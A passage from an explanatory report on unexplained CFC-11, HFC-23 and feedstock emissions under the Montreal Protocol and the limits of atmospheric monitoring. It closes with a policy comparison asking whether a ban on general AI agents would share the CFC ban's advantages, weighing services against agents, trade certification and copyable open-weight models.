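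The number of plants found is a better reason for doubt. TEAP thought that small plants could each make between 0.1 and 2 Gg a year. To make 20 Gg a year, eastern China would have needed at least ten of the largest or 200 of the smallest. The ministry reported three in total, two of them outside the region. Either inspectors missed most of the plants, or their owners had dismantled them first. The refrigeration expert in Shandong had described small plants that moved regularly. Such plants could easily have disappeared between May 2018, when the news broke, and August, when the national inspections started.

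TEAP also considered the possibility of a large plant making 50 Gg a year, which would remove the need for so many small ones. But inspectors found no sign of one, and a plant that size would be difficult to hide.

Nobody has explained where all the raw material came from either. TEAP calculated that making 40 to 70 Gg of CFC-11 a year would take 45 to 120 Gg of carbon tetrachloride. That is equivalent to between a fifth and more than half of the 203 Gg produced lawfully worldwide in 2014 for feedstock and similar uses. Diversion on this scale should have left large gaps in companies' accounts, unless the companies never recorded the material.

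### Could old foam have caused the rise after all?

*Banked CFC-11 contributes to an unforeseen emission rise and sets back progress* (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers overestimated illegal production because they misunderstood the bank. Its main objection is that earlier models gave every building panel or refrigerator of a given type the same fixed lifespan and didn't adequately account for what happens when people throw them away.

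Their model follows each year's products from the factory to the dump, separately for each use and region. It spreads the end of their lives along a curve:

share still in use after *t* years = exp(−((*t* + 0.5)/*u*)^β)

Here *u* sets the typical lifespan, and β determines how closely the scrapping dates cluster around it. For one common type of building insulation, the model's average values are *u* = 50 and β = 6. Insulation installed in 1970 would then disappear as follows:

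| Year | Share of 1970 insulation still in use |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 95% |
| 2010 | 75% |
| 2020 | 35% |
| 2030 | 4% |

People scrap little of the insulation in its first 30 years and most of it over the next two decades. Emissions from an old bank can therefore rise long after production stops, which a model with a constant leak rate would miss. Liu and colleagues ran the model 10,000 times for each type of foam, varying the lifespans and leak rates. They estimated that without illegal production, world emissions would have been 43 Gg a year in 2014–2018, with a range of 26 to 56 Gg. TEAP's earlier figure was 31 Gg.

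The top of the new range comes close to the measured 69 ± 10 Gg. The model also produces an increase for China, from 8 Gg a year in 2008–2012 to 11 Gg in 2014–2018. Refrigerators accounted for more of China's old CFC-11 than buildings did, and refrigerators wear out sooner. Liu and colleagues also point to western Europe, where another team found elevated CFC-11 emissions in 2013–2021 over an area that includes Belgium and northern France, without any evidence of illegal production.

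This seriously challenges the estimates of the old bank's emissions, but the result depends on how much gas escapes from scrapped foam, and published figures run from 20% to 100%. In the model, products containing about 65 Gg of CFC-11 reached the end of their lives each year in 2014–2018, while products still in use leaked another 13 Gg. The two sources add up to 26 Gg a year at a 20% release and 78 Gg at 100%, which is more than all the CFC-11 that scientists measured. Because the release rate can vary this much, the model can match the total emissions without showing that old foam caused the rise.

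The fall in 2019 is much harder to explain by emissions from the bank. Scrapping follows a smooth curve, so these emissions could not have fallen by 18 Gg worldwide in a year unless people in many places suddenly stopped throwing out old products or started destroying the gas in them. In the model, China's emissions fell by only 1 Gg between 2017 and 2019, from 11 to 10 Gg, while Park's measurements show a drop of about 10 Gg from the 2014–2017 average in eastern China alone.

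Yi and others (2021) partly support Liu and colleagues. They estimated that emissions from the whole of China fell from 13.9 ± 2.4 Gg in 2017 to 10.9 ± 1.7 Gg in 2019, a much smaller fall than Park's team found, and the two sets of figures are hard to reconcile. But even if Yi's team was right about China, the bank would not explain the sharp global decline that both networks measured.

Emissions of carbon tetrachloride from eastern China rose and fell during the same period. The bank does not explain this either, because breaking old foam should not release that gas. Liu and colleagues do not discuss the cause, and the rise is difficult to account for without some new production. World emissions of carbon tetrachloride showed no matching change, but the global estimates are too uncertain to rule out a change of about 5 Gg.

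They also argue that production was modest, citing the Chinese inspections, which found ten small users among the 1,172 companies. The inspectors arrived months after newspapers had reported the story, so their results are weak evidence of what the industry had been doing in 2016.

The disagreement over quantity is smaller than it first appears. The study's middle scenario includes 135 Gg of illegal production, with 10 Gg in 2013 and 25 Gg a year in 2014–2018. That total is within Park's range for eastern China and at the bottom of the global study's range. The study's highest scenario includes 390 to 1,100 Gg, which Liu and colleagues consider less plausible.

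The scientific panel concluded in 2021 that several kinds of evidence pointed to new production and use in eastern China, and that increased releases from the bank had not caused the rise. The 2025 model gives little reason to abandon that conclusion, but it is a good reason to distrust the highest production estimates, because they assume that the old bank was leaking much less by 2014 than it may have been. World production of 20 to 50 Gg a year seems most likely, though nobody has confirmed it with production records.

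### The part nobody traced

By the revised figures, eastern China accounted for 7 ± 4 Gg of the global rise of 13 ± 7 Gg, which leaves 6 Gg with no known origin. About 7 Gg of the later fall also came from outside eastern China. Chipperfield and colleagues think that emissions probably also rose in places beyond the range of the monitoring stations.

They may be right, but the figures don't prove it. If the errors on the global and regional estimates are independent, the untraced part of the rise is 6 ± 8 Gg, so it could be zero or larger than the part from eastern China.

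Several places are unlikely sources. Researchers estimated that India as a whole emitted 1.7 Gg a year, based on 175 air samples that aircraft collected over the north of the country in the summer of 2016. Emissions from the United States and north-western Europe appeared to be declining, and Australia's were only about 0.3 Gg a year. The rest of China is an obvious candidate because of the plants in Henan, but much of Asia, Africa and South America can't be ruled out either, because too few measurements were taken there.

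The trade publication CHEManager reported that China denied being the main source and argued that the emissions were too large to have come from one source. The untraced emissions could have come from other sources, but they don't weaken the evidence that emissions from eastern China roughly doubled.

### The delay to ozone recovery

The damage to the ozone layer was small because the emissions stayed high for only about five years. Chipperfield and colleagues calculate that every 1,000 Gg of extra CFC-11 delays the global ozone layer's return to its 1980 level by about three years. For the Antarctic ozone hole, the delay is four to seven years. The excess by 2019 was between 120 and 440 Gg, so the delays come to:

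| | Delay from emissions in 2012–2019 |
|---|---|
| Global ozone layer | 0.4 to 1.3 years |
| Antarctic ozone hole | 0.5 to 3.1 years |

If world emissions had stayed at 67 Gg a year, ozone-destroying chlorine would have taken about 7 years longer to return to its 1980 level over the middle latitudes and 20 years longer over the poles, according to the panel's 2018 assessment.

The illegal foam will add to the delay as it leaks. Chipperfield and colleagues expect another 60 to 200 Gg to escape between 2020 and 2060, which at the same rate would delay the global ozone layer's recovery by a further two to seven months. Much more will come from legally made products. In the middle scenario of Liu and colleagues, 980 Gg escapes between 2025 and 2100, compared with 890 Gg if there had been no illegal production. They estimate that collecting old products and destroying 85% of the CFC-11 in scrapped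 foam from 2025 onwards would have prevented about half of those emissions, and that starting in 2030 would prevent 42%.

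## What does atmospheric monitoring still miss?

Scientists detected the new CFC-11 emissions and traced about half of the rise to eastern China, and the emissions fell after the Chinese government acted. But success at one step does not guarantee success at the next. Scientists have known for years that emissions of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, are far higher than governments report, but they have located the sources of less than half of the gas, and emissions have hardly changed since 2022. When gases leak from lawful chemical plants, it is often unclear whether anyone has broken a rule.

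### HFC-23, a by-product that factories should destroy

HFC-23 is a by-product of making HCFC-22. Factories replace two of the three chlorine atoms in chloroform with fluorine, but in a few molecules fluorine replaces all three. Without controls, a factory releases 1 to 4 tonnes of HFC-23 for every 100 tonnes of HCFC-22 it makes. HFC-23 doesn't deplete ozone, but a tonne of it warms the climate about as much as 14,600 tonnes of carbon dioxide, according to Cooling Post's *Report highlights unexplained CFC emissions*. The 2016 Kigali Amendment on HFCs requires countries to destroy this by-product "to the extent practicable". The duty began in 2020, or when a country ratified the amendment if that was later.

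Adam and colleagues (2024), in *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment*, estimated world emissions of 14.0 ± 0.9 Gg in 2023, five times what governments had reported. That comparison set measurements for 2023 against reports for 2021. The Protocol's Scientific Assessment Panel came to almost the same total, 14.2 ± 0.7 Gg, in a report by Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues (2025), *Response to Decision XXXVI/3*. How large the discrepancy looks depends on which reports one uses:

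| Reported emissions | Amount (Gg) | Measured emissions in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports for 2021, used by Adam and colleagues | about 2.8 | 5 times as high |
| Reports to the ozone and climate treaties, combined by the panel for 2023 | about 2.1 | 7 times as high |
| Reports to the Ozone Secretariat for 2023 | 0.96 | 15 times as high |

The Ozone Secretariat's total is the lowest because it covers only factories that make HCFCs and HFCs. Electronics plants and some other industries also emit HFC-23. TEAP's *Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (2026) adds 0.5 to 2.5 Gg a year for these other sources, which brings the expected total to between 1.5 and 3.5 Gg. The fairest comparison is probably with this larger total, and measured emissions are four to nine times as high.

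The newest measurements come from the 2026 *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) has released the executive summary, and the full report is due at the end of the year. The assessment, as quoted by TEAP, estimates that HFC-23 emissions were 14 ± 1 Gg in each year from 2022 to 2024. Governments reported 1.0 Gg to the Ozone Secretariat for 2024, so the gap between estimated and reported emissions is about the same as it was before.

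### Where does the HFC-23 come from?

Stations in a few regions can measure local emissions, and the panel added up their results for 2023:

| Region | Emissions (Gg) |
|---|---|
| Eastern China | 5.6 ± 0.7 |
| South Korea, North Korea and western Japan | 0.34 |
| North-western Europe | 0.15 |
| Australia | 0.03 |
| Everywhere else | about 8.1 |

Scientists estimated eastern China's share, about 40% of the world total, from measurements at Gosan, the Korean station that helped trace CFC-11. China reported only 0.9 Gg for the whole country. Eastern China's emissions had been higher in 2019, at 8.0 Gg. Their decline accounts for about 80% of the global fall between 2019 and 2023, but most of that decline came before 2022.

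Some rich countries also emitted more than they reported, although the amounts were small. South Korea emitted 0.23 Gg but had reported less than 0.01 Gg to the Ozone Secretariat. North-western Europe emitted 0.15 Gg but had declared only 0.02 Gg in its most recent reports to the climate treaty. Australia, however, emitted about half of what it reported. Together, these discrepancies outside China explain no more than 4% of the global gap.

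The 8.1 Gg in the last row is harder to explain. Argentina, India, Mexico, Russia and the United States reported generating HFC-23 in 2023, and there is no estimate from air measurements for any of them after 2019. But together they reported only 1.7 Gg, about 7% of the 24.4 Gg that factories worldwide reported generating. Even if they had released all of it, 6.4 Gg would still be unexplained.

The remainder could have come from parts of China that Gosan cannot measure well. China reported generating 19.3 Gg of HFC-23, which is enough to account for the remainder, but nobody knows what fraction of the country's emissions reaches the station. Some of the gas could also come from factories that left it out of their reports, or from a process that nobody has recognised as a source. Countries report generation voluntarily, and TEAP notes that some known producers of HCFC-22 don't.

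### Why hasn't the gap closed?

Between 1995 and 2014, measured emissions exceeded the expected amount by an average of only 0.7 ± 1.0 Gg a year. During part of that time, factories in developing countries destroyed HFC-23 under the Clean Development Mechanism, a United Nations scheme that verified the destruction and issued carbon credits for it. They destroyed almost 10 Gg a year in 2010 and 2011, mostly in China.

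From 2015 the gap grew to about 15 Gg a year within five years. Over the same period, a few developing countries reported a similarly large increase in the HFC-23 they destroyed or used as feedstock. If they had done all they reported, the emissions measured from the air should have fallen steeply, but they rose.

This timing suggests that factories destroyed less HFC-23 than they reported. They did destroy some, because otherwise emissions would have been even higher. If all 14.2 Gg emitted in 2023 came from the 24.4 Gg that factories reported generating, about 10 Gg did not escape, compared with the 23 Gg that governments reported. Ben Adam, who led the 2024 study, said in the Inside Climate News article *A Restricted Climate Super Pollutant Is Pumped Out at Far Higher Levels* that countries "are, for whatever reason, not destroying" the gas.

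Montzka and colleagues are more cautious. They write that the measurements cannot distinguish false reports of destruction from an unknown source, or from a known source that emits more than expected. They could rule out atmospheric chemistry as a major source of HFC-23. Some newer refrigerants break down in sunlight into a compound that can turn into HFC-23, but two laboratory studies published in 2025 found that only about 0.17% of the compound's molecules do so, which limits the contribution to less than 0.22 Gg a year.

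TEAP looked for an industrial source that had started or grown rapidly since 2015 and found none. It calls the remaining difference, roughly 10 Gg a year, unexplained and asks whether governments' reports cover every source. Incomplete destruction still seems the more likely explanation, because an unknown source would have had to appear just when reported destruction rose.

Inspectors can learn little from the emissions reported for factories. India reported zero emissions every year from 2021 to 2024. Mexico's one plant reported 128.5 tonnes in 2021 and only 0.4 kilograms in 2024. A good incinerator can destroy nearly all of the gas, so these reports may be true. But TEAP could not explain why emissions per plant varied so much between countries, and governments don't describe their methods in enough detail for inspectors to tell whether they are all counting the same things.

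Even if scientists located all the missing HFC-23, stopping the emissions would be harder than it was with CFC-11. Making CFC-11 was itself illegal, so the Chinese authorities could demolish a hidden plant. An HCFC-22 plant usually has a lawful purpose, because HCFC-22 is the feedstock for non-stick plastics, and making it always generates some HFC-23. An inspector therefore has to establish whether the incinerator that destroys the HFC-23 ran properly every day of the year.

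The rule makes this harder because "to the extent practicable" sets no numerical limit. The Multilateral Fund assumes that a well-run plant emits 0.1% as much HFC-23 as the HCFC-22 it produces. At that rate, making the 1,175 Gg of HCFC-22 that factories reported for 2023 would have emitted 1.2 Gg of HFC-23. Measured emissions were twelve times as high, so some countries are very probably in breach. The treaty's committee would still have to decide which ones, and it relies on the countries' own data.

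China later adopted stricter rules. Since 1 March 2026, it has prohibited factories from releasing by-product HFC-23 directly, according to IGSD's *China Strengthens Lifecycle Management of Ozone‑Depleting Substances and HFCs*. Factories must destroy any they don't use, write a monitoring plan, measure emissions by a standard method and look for leaks. These rules give inspectors more definite requirements to enforce than the treaty does. Published measurements run only to 2024, so they can't yet show whether the rules work.

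### Leaks from lawful factories

Feedstock leaks are a problem of a different kind, because the treaty sets no limit on them. The original assumption that 0.5% would escape has also proved far too low. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*, use 3.6% for most of these chemicals:

| Stage | Share that escapes |
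|---|---|
| Making the feedstock | 2.5% |
| Storing and transporting it | 0.5% |
| Turning it into the final product | 0.6% |

The figure used for carbon tetrachloride is 4.3%. Global feedstock use also rose 163% between 2000 and 2024. Part of the growth comes from efforts to protect the climate, because factories need carbon tetrachloride to make HFOs, the refrigerants that are replacing HFCs.

These lawful leaks can hide illegal production. Suppose factories use 300 Gg of carbon tetrachloride as feedstock in a year (an invented round figure). At a leak rate of 0.5% they release 1.5 Gg, and at 4.3% they release 12.9 Gg. If scientists' estimate of the rate is wrong by 1.6 percentage points, their estimate of lawful emissions is wrong by 4.8 Gg. Carbon tetrachloride emissions from eastern China rose by about that much during the years of illegal CFC-11 production. Scientists noticed the rise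 because the Gosan station was nearby. If they had had only the global total, they could easily have mistaken the rise for leaks from lawful plants.

There is also some risk of circular reasoning. Carbon tetrachloride emissions stayed at tens of thousands of tonnes a year after 2010, well above what known sources could explain, and researchers raised the assumed leak rate partly to close that gap. If some of the excess came from illegal production, they would have counted it as lawful leakage. This is less of a worry for most other feedstocks, because a separate estimate built up from the stages in the table agrees with the one from air measurements.

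In 2023 scientists reported that emissions of five CFCs had risen between 2010 and 2020, the decade after the worldwide ban. The Verge pointed to the feedstock exemption. Reimann and colleagues add that factories also make some CFCs as unwanted by-products. For example, making HFC-125, a common refrigerant ingredient, also produces CFC-115. Nobody uses this CFC-115, so factories could separate and destroy it. Old equipment can't explain the continuing emissions of such minor CFCs, because it now contains hardly any of them.

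A rise in one of these gases is therefore much weaker evidence of cheating than the rise in CFC-11, which had almost no lawful production after 2010. When a gas still has a lawful use or forms as a by-product, a rise may just mean that a legal industry is growing.

The harm may be greater than from the illegal trade, however. Reimann and colleagues projected emissions under three assumptions about how much feedstock escapes from 2024 onwards. They express the totals as the amount of CFC-11 that would destroy as much ozone:

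| Feedstock that escapes | Emissions in 2050 (Gg of CFC-11 equivalent) | Ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine back at the 1980 level |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 2065 |
| 0.5% | 30 | 2066 |
| Current rates | 63 (55–75) | 2073 (2072–2077) |

If leaks fell to the level that governments originally assumed, the ozone layer over the middle latitudes, where most people live, would recover about seven years sooner. The illegal CFC-11 emissions of 2012–2019 delayed the recovery of the global ozone layer by 1.3 years at most. The seven-year figure is a projection that depends on how much carbon tetrachloride industry will need. Reimann and colleagues assume growth of 4% a year until 2034 and none after that, but acknowledge that long-term demand is difficult to predict. By 2050 the extra leaks would also warm the climate as much as about 300 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, according to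 the University of Bristol's *Industrial chemicals delay recovery of the ozone layer*.

Before this research, the forecast date for ozone recovery had already slipped from 2049, in a 2006 assessment, to 2066, in the 2022 one, according to the University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery*. Emissions from feedstocks and leaking old equipment account for only part of the 17-year delay, because changes in the models also contributed.

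China's new rules also cover some of this. Companies that use more than 1,500 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride a year as feedstock must install automatic meters connected to the authorities' network. Sellers of ready-mixed foam ingredients, the product in which suppliers had hidden CFC-11, must register with their city's environment office.

### CFC-12 in China

Air measurements can also support a government's claim that it is complying. In *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied inverse modelling to 6,814 measurements from three Chinese stations in 2024. They estimated that China emitted 3.6 ± 0.8 Gg of CFC-12 that year, down 72% from 12.7 ± 2.2 Gg in 2016, or about 15% a year.

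The group also made a new bottom-up estimate of emissions from equipment that still contained CFC-12, and it broadly agreed with the measurements. This agreement is better evidence against secret production than the fall in emissions. Illegal plants were making CFC-11 in 2016, and probably some CFC-12 with it, so emissions would have dropped when those plants closed even if someone had kept a smaller operation going. If old equipment can account for the remaining emissions, little can be coming from secret production, though a small plant's emissions could still fall within the uncertainty of 0.8 Gg.

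China's 3.6 Gg was 22.6% of the world total, which leaves about 12 Gg from all other countries that nobody has traced. Most of these countries have no emissions estimate based on air measurements, and the latest estimates for the rest are from before 2022. The 12 Gg may all be coming lawfully from old refrigerators, but no government except China's can currently show this for its own country.

### Regions without a station

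Tracing a gas to its source requires a nearby monitoring station, and many regions have none. For HFC-23, Environmental Health News' *China’s chemical plants release dangerous greenhouse gas far above reported levels* lists central China, India and Russia as poorly covered. The gaps are widest in the global South.

A new station needs a site downwind of industry, automatic instruments like Gosan's, reference gases that make its results comparable with those of other networks, trained staff, and reliable funding for many years. A station that opened in 2027 could estimate how much CFC-12 a region was emitting then, but it couldn't show whether emissions had risen since 2020. If governments wait to build a station until they suspect a violation, they will have no earlier measurements for comparison.

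A new monitoring station needs money and equipment, and governments also have to agree on who runs it, who owns the data and who is liable if something goes wrong. The host country takes a political risk because the station is likely to expose that country's own factories first.

Some existing measurements are at risk. In September 2026 WMO warned that the network of ground stations tracking the ozone layer's recovery was shrinking, as Arete News reported in *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). The warning concerned measurements of ozone, not the CFC measurements that exposed the illegal production. But Environmental Health News reported that NASA, which supports CFC monitoring, also faced budget cuts.

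A country could be making CFCs illegally while the ozone hole shrinks, so ozone measurements can't make up for a loss of gas measurements. The Antarctic ozone hole of 2025 was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026). Ozone loss peaked on 29 September at 36.7 million tonnes, compared with an average of 50.1 million tonnes in 1990–2010. But the size of the hole varies with each year's weather, and chlorine from decades of past emissions affects it far more than a factory's emissions from the previous year.

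### What governments decided in Kigali

The Protocol's members adopted decisions on both HFC-23 and regional monitoring in November 2025, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025). The difference between measured and reported emissions was one of the more contentious subjects at that meeting. The members made less progress a year later in Kigali.

The parties discussed new monitoring stations in regions that have few, especially in the global South. The Ozone Secretariat reports that everyone acknowledged the issue's importance but could not agree on matters such as the arrangements for host countries. The parties adopted no decision on monitoring or on illegal trade.

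The parties to the Montreal Protocol did adopt a decision on HFC-23. It asks the scientific panel for more analysis and encourages countries to share emission estimates based on air measurements, along with any research into the causes. Sharing is voluntary, so a government that suspects its own factories can withhold its data. Governments without a monitoring station nearby have no measurements to share.

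## Would a ban on general AI agents have the same advantages?

A ban on general AI agents would have only some of the advantages that helped the CFC ban succeed. Substitutes for CFCs existed or could be developed, a few companies made most of the gas, and the largest of them expected to profit from the change. Countries outside the treaty stood to lose trade, and the old equipment eventually wore out. Similarly, few companies can build the most capable AI models, and most countries would need imported chips to build their own. But agents are a growing business, and copies of AI models don't wear out. Researchers disagree about whether AI services could replace agents at a reasonable cost.

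### Can AI services do the work of agents?

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that a collection of AI services can be as general as an agent, although no single system in it pursues open-ended goals. Customers want particular jobs done, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or proving a theorem, and no single job of this kind needs every skill an AI system could have. The collection could also take on new jobs if AI systems automated the development of services, which is itself a series of tasks: deciding what a service should do, building it, testing it and upgrading it. People could then order a new service whenever they needed one.

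Drexler gives engineering design as an example. One system discusses with the customer what to build, and another turns the discussion into technical specifications. Others generate, simulate and score designs, and people choose from the results. Engineers can test each part separately and have independent systems criticise each other's work. He concludes that general agents offer "no compelling value".

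By general agents he means systems that can rewrite and improve themselves. His services can include agents with stable, limited tasks, so his argument gives little support to a ban that would cover every shopping assistant. He also sees no sharp line between safe services and dangerous agents. A laboratory can tell CFC-11 from its substitute, but legislators would have to decide how many tools and how many unsupervised hours make a service an agent. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that AI systems tend to behave more like agents as training makes them more effective. If so, further training could turn some services into agents under the law's definition.

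Services also need people to run them, which is the best reason to doubt that they are a good substitute. The independent writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents have an economic advantage over systems that need human approval for every action. Ngo (2019) argues in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* that a company has no reason to keep a chief executive who can no longer improve on an AI system's advice. He adds that many tasks don't divide neatly. To write an essay about someone's ideas, he had to keep the whole picture in mind and revise it as he wrote, and he doesn't see how separate services would share that work.

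Drexler replies that people making large strategic decisions usually have time to choose from a list of good options. In AI research, people can set goals and monitor the results without taking part in every step. He accepts that the need for speed favours AI control in missile defence and financial trading.

Each side may be right about some jobs. Suppose finding customers for a small business takes 20 steps (the figures here are invented). If the business uses a separate service for each step, an employee paid $30 an hour spends three minutes after each one checking the result and starting the next service. That adds up to an hour of work, or $30. An agent would do all 20 steps without the employee.

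| Computing cost per job | Total cost with services | Total cost with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| $7 | $37 | $7 |
| $1 | $31 | $1 |

When computing gets cheaper, services go from costing about five times as much as the agent to 31 times as much. A price drop of this size is realistic. OpenAI says its GPT-6.2 Sol model costs about one-seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*).

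The extra $30 hardly matters for a decision worth $10 million, but it makes services for ordering groceries too expensive. By comparison, a substitute that cost ten times as much as CFC-12 added about $9 to the price of a $600 refrigerator.

The employee also catches mistakes. Assuming the employee would have caught them all, an agent working alone that ruined one job in ten, at $300 per failure, would add an average of $30 a job and cancel the saving. If it ruined one in a hundred, failures would add only $3 a job. Services therefore compete best where agents are unreliable or mistakes are expensive, and they will become less competitive if agents improve.

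Sytsma's RAND study *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (2025) estimated the difference for a whole economy. It simulated growth from 2025 to 2045 in a "Tool World", where AI only assists people, and an "Agent World", where it can replace them and copy itself. Agent World's economy grew 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average and was about 3.6 times as large as Tool World's by 2045. The median difference in growth was 2.6 points. A few extreme simulations must be pulling up the 3.6, because a steady advantage of 3.8 points would make an economy only about 2.1 times as large after 20 years, and an advantage of 2.6 points would make it about 1.7 times as large.

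Much of the model's result also follows from Sytsma's assumptions that the human population limits growth in Tool World and that developers have made the agents safe. He calculates that, to be worthwhile, staying with tools would have to bring other benefits, such as safety, worth 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's GDP. In the 1980s the American government found that the benefits of controlling CFCs far exceeded the costs. A government that took the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously might reach the same conclusion about controlling agents, but it would have to accept a much larger economic loss.

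Trials in real firms would be better evidence. Researchers could take one underlying model, randomly assign similar jobs either to an agent or to services that employees run, and compare the total costs, including computing, wages, delays and mistakes. If services cost at most, say, 10% more than agents for ordinary office work, and the gap didn't grow with the next model, Drexler's case would be strong. Customers' choices would also be evidence. Electronics firms cut their use of CFC solvents well before the deadline. If firms that were free to use agents kept choosing services, or still approved each action by hand after months of experience, the loss from a ban would probably be small. At present, demand seems to be moving towards agents.

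### Who makes agents, and would they gain from a ban?

OpenAI launched its Dots agents in September 2026. They can browse the web, send emails and make purchases using the accounts a user connects. At first they were available only on a $100-a-month plan, but Forlini reports that in December OpenAI opened them to $20-a-month subscribers and to users in Europe. Dots compete with Meta's popular agent, Muse, and a similar one from the startup Instinct.

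A ban on agents like these might be easier to carry out than the CFC ban. The Stimson Center cites a count of only 15 manufacturers of ozone-depleting chemicals when concern about the ozone hole began, and only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models. Each of OpenAI's Dots agents also runs on its own cloud computer, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026), so OpenAI could shut them all down at once, whereas no chemical company could remove the CFC-12 from its customers' cars.

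AI companies, however, have much less reason to cooperate than CFC producers did. By the time DuPont supported controls, CFCs brought in 2.2% of its revenue, at thin margins. The *If Anyone Builds It* website points out that AI companies are making their systems more agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. Forlini cites reports that OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year and is struggling to raise $20 billion from investors. It would be hard to persuade a company in that position to give up one of its main new products.

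A ban could still benefit AI companies. Agents use a lot of computing power, so companies may be giving up less profit than the popularity of agents suggests. The companies also compete with models that anyone can download for free. If a ban drove those models out of the market, companies might charge more for licensed services, much as DuPont hoped to sell expensive refrigerants once cheap CFCs were gone. And if strict national rules looked inevitable, an American company might prefer a treaty that also bound its foreign competitors. DuPont probably changed its position in 1986 mainly for this reason. For now, though, OpenAI and Meta are competing to sell agents.

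### Refusing trade with uncertified countries

If only one country banned agents, developers could serve its customers from abroad. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes trade restrictions for this kind of problem. Governments would create an International AI Organization to certify countries, and national regulators would supervise the companies. To be certified, a country would have to adopt common safety standards in its own law and show that it could enforce them. The paper proposes minimum standards for advanced AI, and governments could include a ban on general agents among them.

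The restrictions resemble Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol, with some important differences:

| | Article 4 | Certification proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who loses trade | Countries outside the treaty, unless they show that they meet its limits | Countries without a certificate |
| Imports that others refuse | CFCs and listed products containing them | AI products and other goods whose supply chains include uncertified AI |
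| Exports that others refuse | CFCs | AI chips, models and other inputs |

One weakness of Article 4 is that a country could join and then ignore its obligations. Certification would address this by also requiring the country to pass an assessment of how well it enforced the rules. The country could still cheat if the assessors missed a secret project.

Trager and colleagues also suggest that countries should have to write the trade restrictions into their own laws before they can be certified. Governments usually prefer to leave the burden of punishing a rule-breaker to others. This requirement would make punishment automatic unless governments acted together to prevent it. But the stricter agreement would be harder to start, and it could unravel if a few large markets left, much as in Barrett's threshold argument.

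The import restrictions would be the hardest part to enforce. Governments gave up on banning products made with CFCs because a circuit board cleaned with CFC-113 carried no trace of it. A refrigerator designed by an agent would likewise look the same as one designed by engineers using AI services. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical products. The threat of restrictions might still persuade an exporting country to join, as it probably did with South Korea, but only until its officials realised that nobody could enforce them.

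Export restrictions look more promising because AI chips are physical goods and their supply chains are highly concentrated. Without new chips, a country would struggle to train an advanced model. But running an existing model takes much less computing power, so chip controls would do more to slow the next generation of agents than to stop people using the current one.

The United States and China would be the hardest countries to bring in. The nuclear powers wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons, but Trager and colleagues see less agreement among powerful states about regulating AI. The United States and China also have large home markets, which weakens any trade threat against them. Payments helped to bring China and India into the Montreal Protocol. The certification proposal offers help with monitoring and access to safe AI technology, but these would appeal more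 to countries without advanced AI companies.

### Copies that don't wear out

Many companies now use open-weight AI models, which developers can't switch off because they have published the weights (the numbers a model has learned in training) for anyone to download. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on China, found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track. According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the report's examples were Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which owns the coding tool Cursor.

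IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models, and neither company has paid the developers.

Most of these uses look like AI services, which a ban on agents would still allow. But a company can turn a model into an agent by adding software that lets it plan, use tools and respond to the results. The model's weights therefore resemble carbon tetrachloride, which a factory can lawfully own as feedstock or use to make illegal CFC-11. Unlike carbon tetrachloride, which is used up in making CFC-11, the weights remain intact when the agent runs.

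This also weakens the advantage of having few producers. Every new tonne of CFC-12 had to come from a chemical plant, so closing the plants eventually ended the supply. But anyone who has a model's weights can copy them. Sending a hypothetical 500-gigabyte file over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes a little over an hour and costs almost nothing.

Destroying most of the existing stock would achieve less under a ban on AI agents than under a ban on CFCs, because the remaining models can be copied. If officials destroyed 99% of 1,000 tonnes of CFC-12 on the day a ban began, the remaining 10 tonnes could service only a limited number of cars, and some of the gas would leak away each year. If they destroyed the same share of 1,000 copies of a model, someone could turn the remaining 10 back into 1,000 within a day. The copies also don't decay. Demand for CFC-12 fell as old cars were scrapped,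 but a copy from 2026 could still work in 2046 on a suitable computer.

Two things would limit the use of old copies. Chips fail and need replacing, and a large covert operation would need many of them. Old models would also become less attractive as better legal services appeared. But Drexler acknowledges that those services could help someone build a new agent, so progress in legal AI would make the ban both easier to accept and harder to maintain.

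Even companies that obeyed a ban on the models themselves would need time to replace them. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one Chinese model, which it had built into a larger system, could take six months. The committees compared this to the problem with telephone equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers kept buying after Congress warned about it in 2012 because it was cheap and worked. The committees' chairmen now want American developers to offer their own open-weight models. That might reduce dependence on China, but it would also create more models that nobody can withdraw.

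### Does the ozone comparison mislead?

Some people think the Montreal Protocol has little to teach about AI because the ozone problem was unusually easy. In a discussion that Tom Dlal started on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2024, one participant called it "exceptionally easy" because the industry was concentrated, had few plants and could readily switch to substitutes. Someone replied that only a handful of companies, all in one country, had the most advanced models, so governments could pause them for a while fairly easily. They added that successes were worth studying anyway because people can underestimate what political will can achieve.

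The reply is right about concentration, at least among companies developing the most advanced models, but it was more convincing in 2024. The House Homeland Security Committee now describes Chinese open-weight models as performing close to the best. A pause would also leave existing copies in use. It might delay more capable agents, which is a more modest aim than ending the use of agents.

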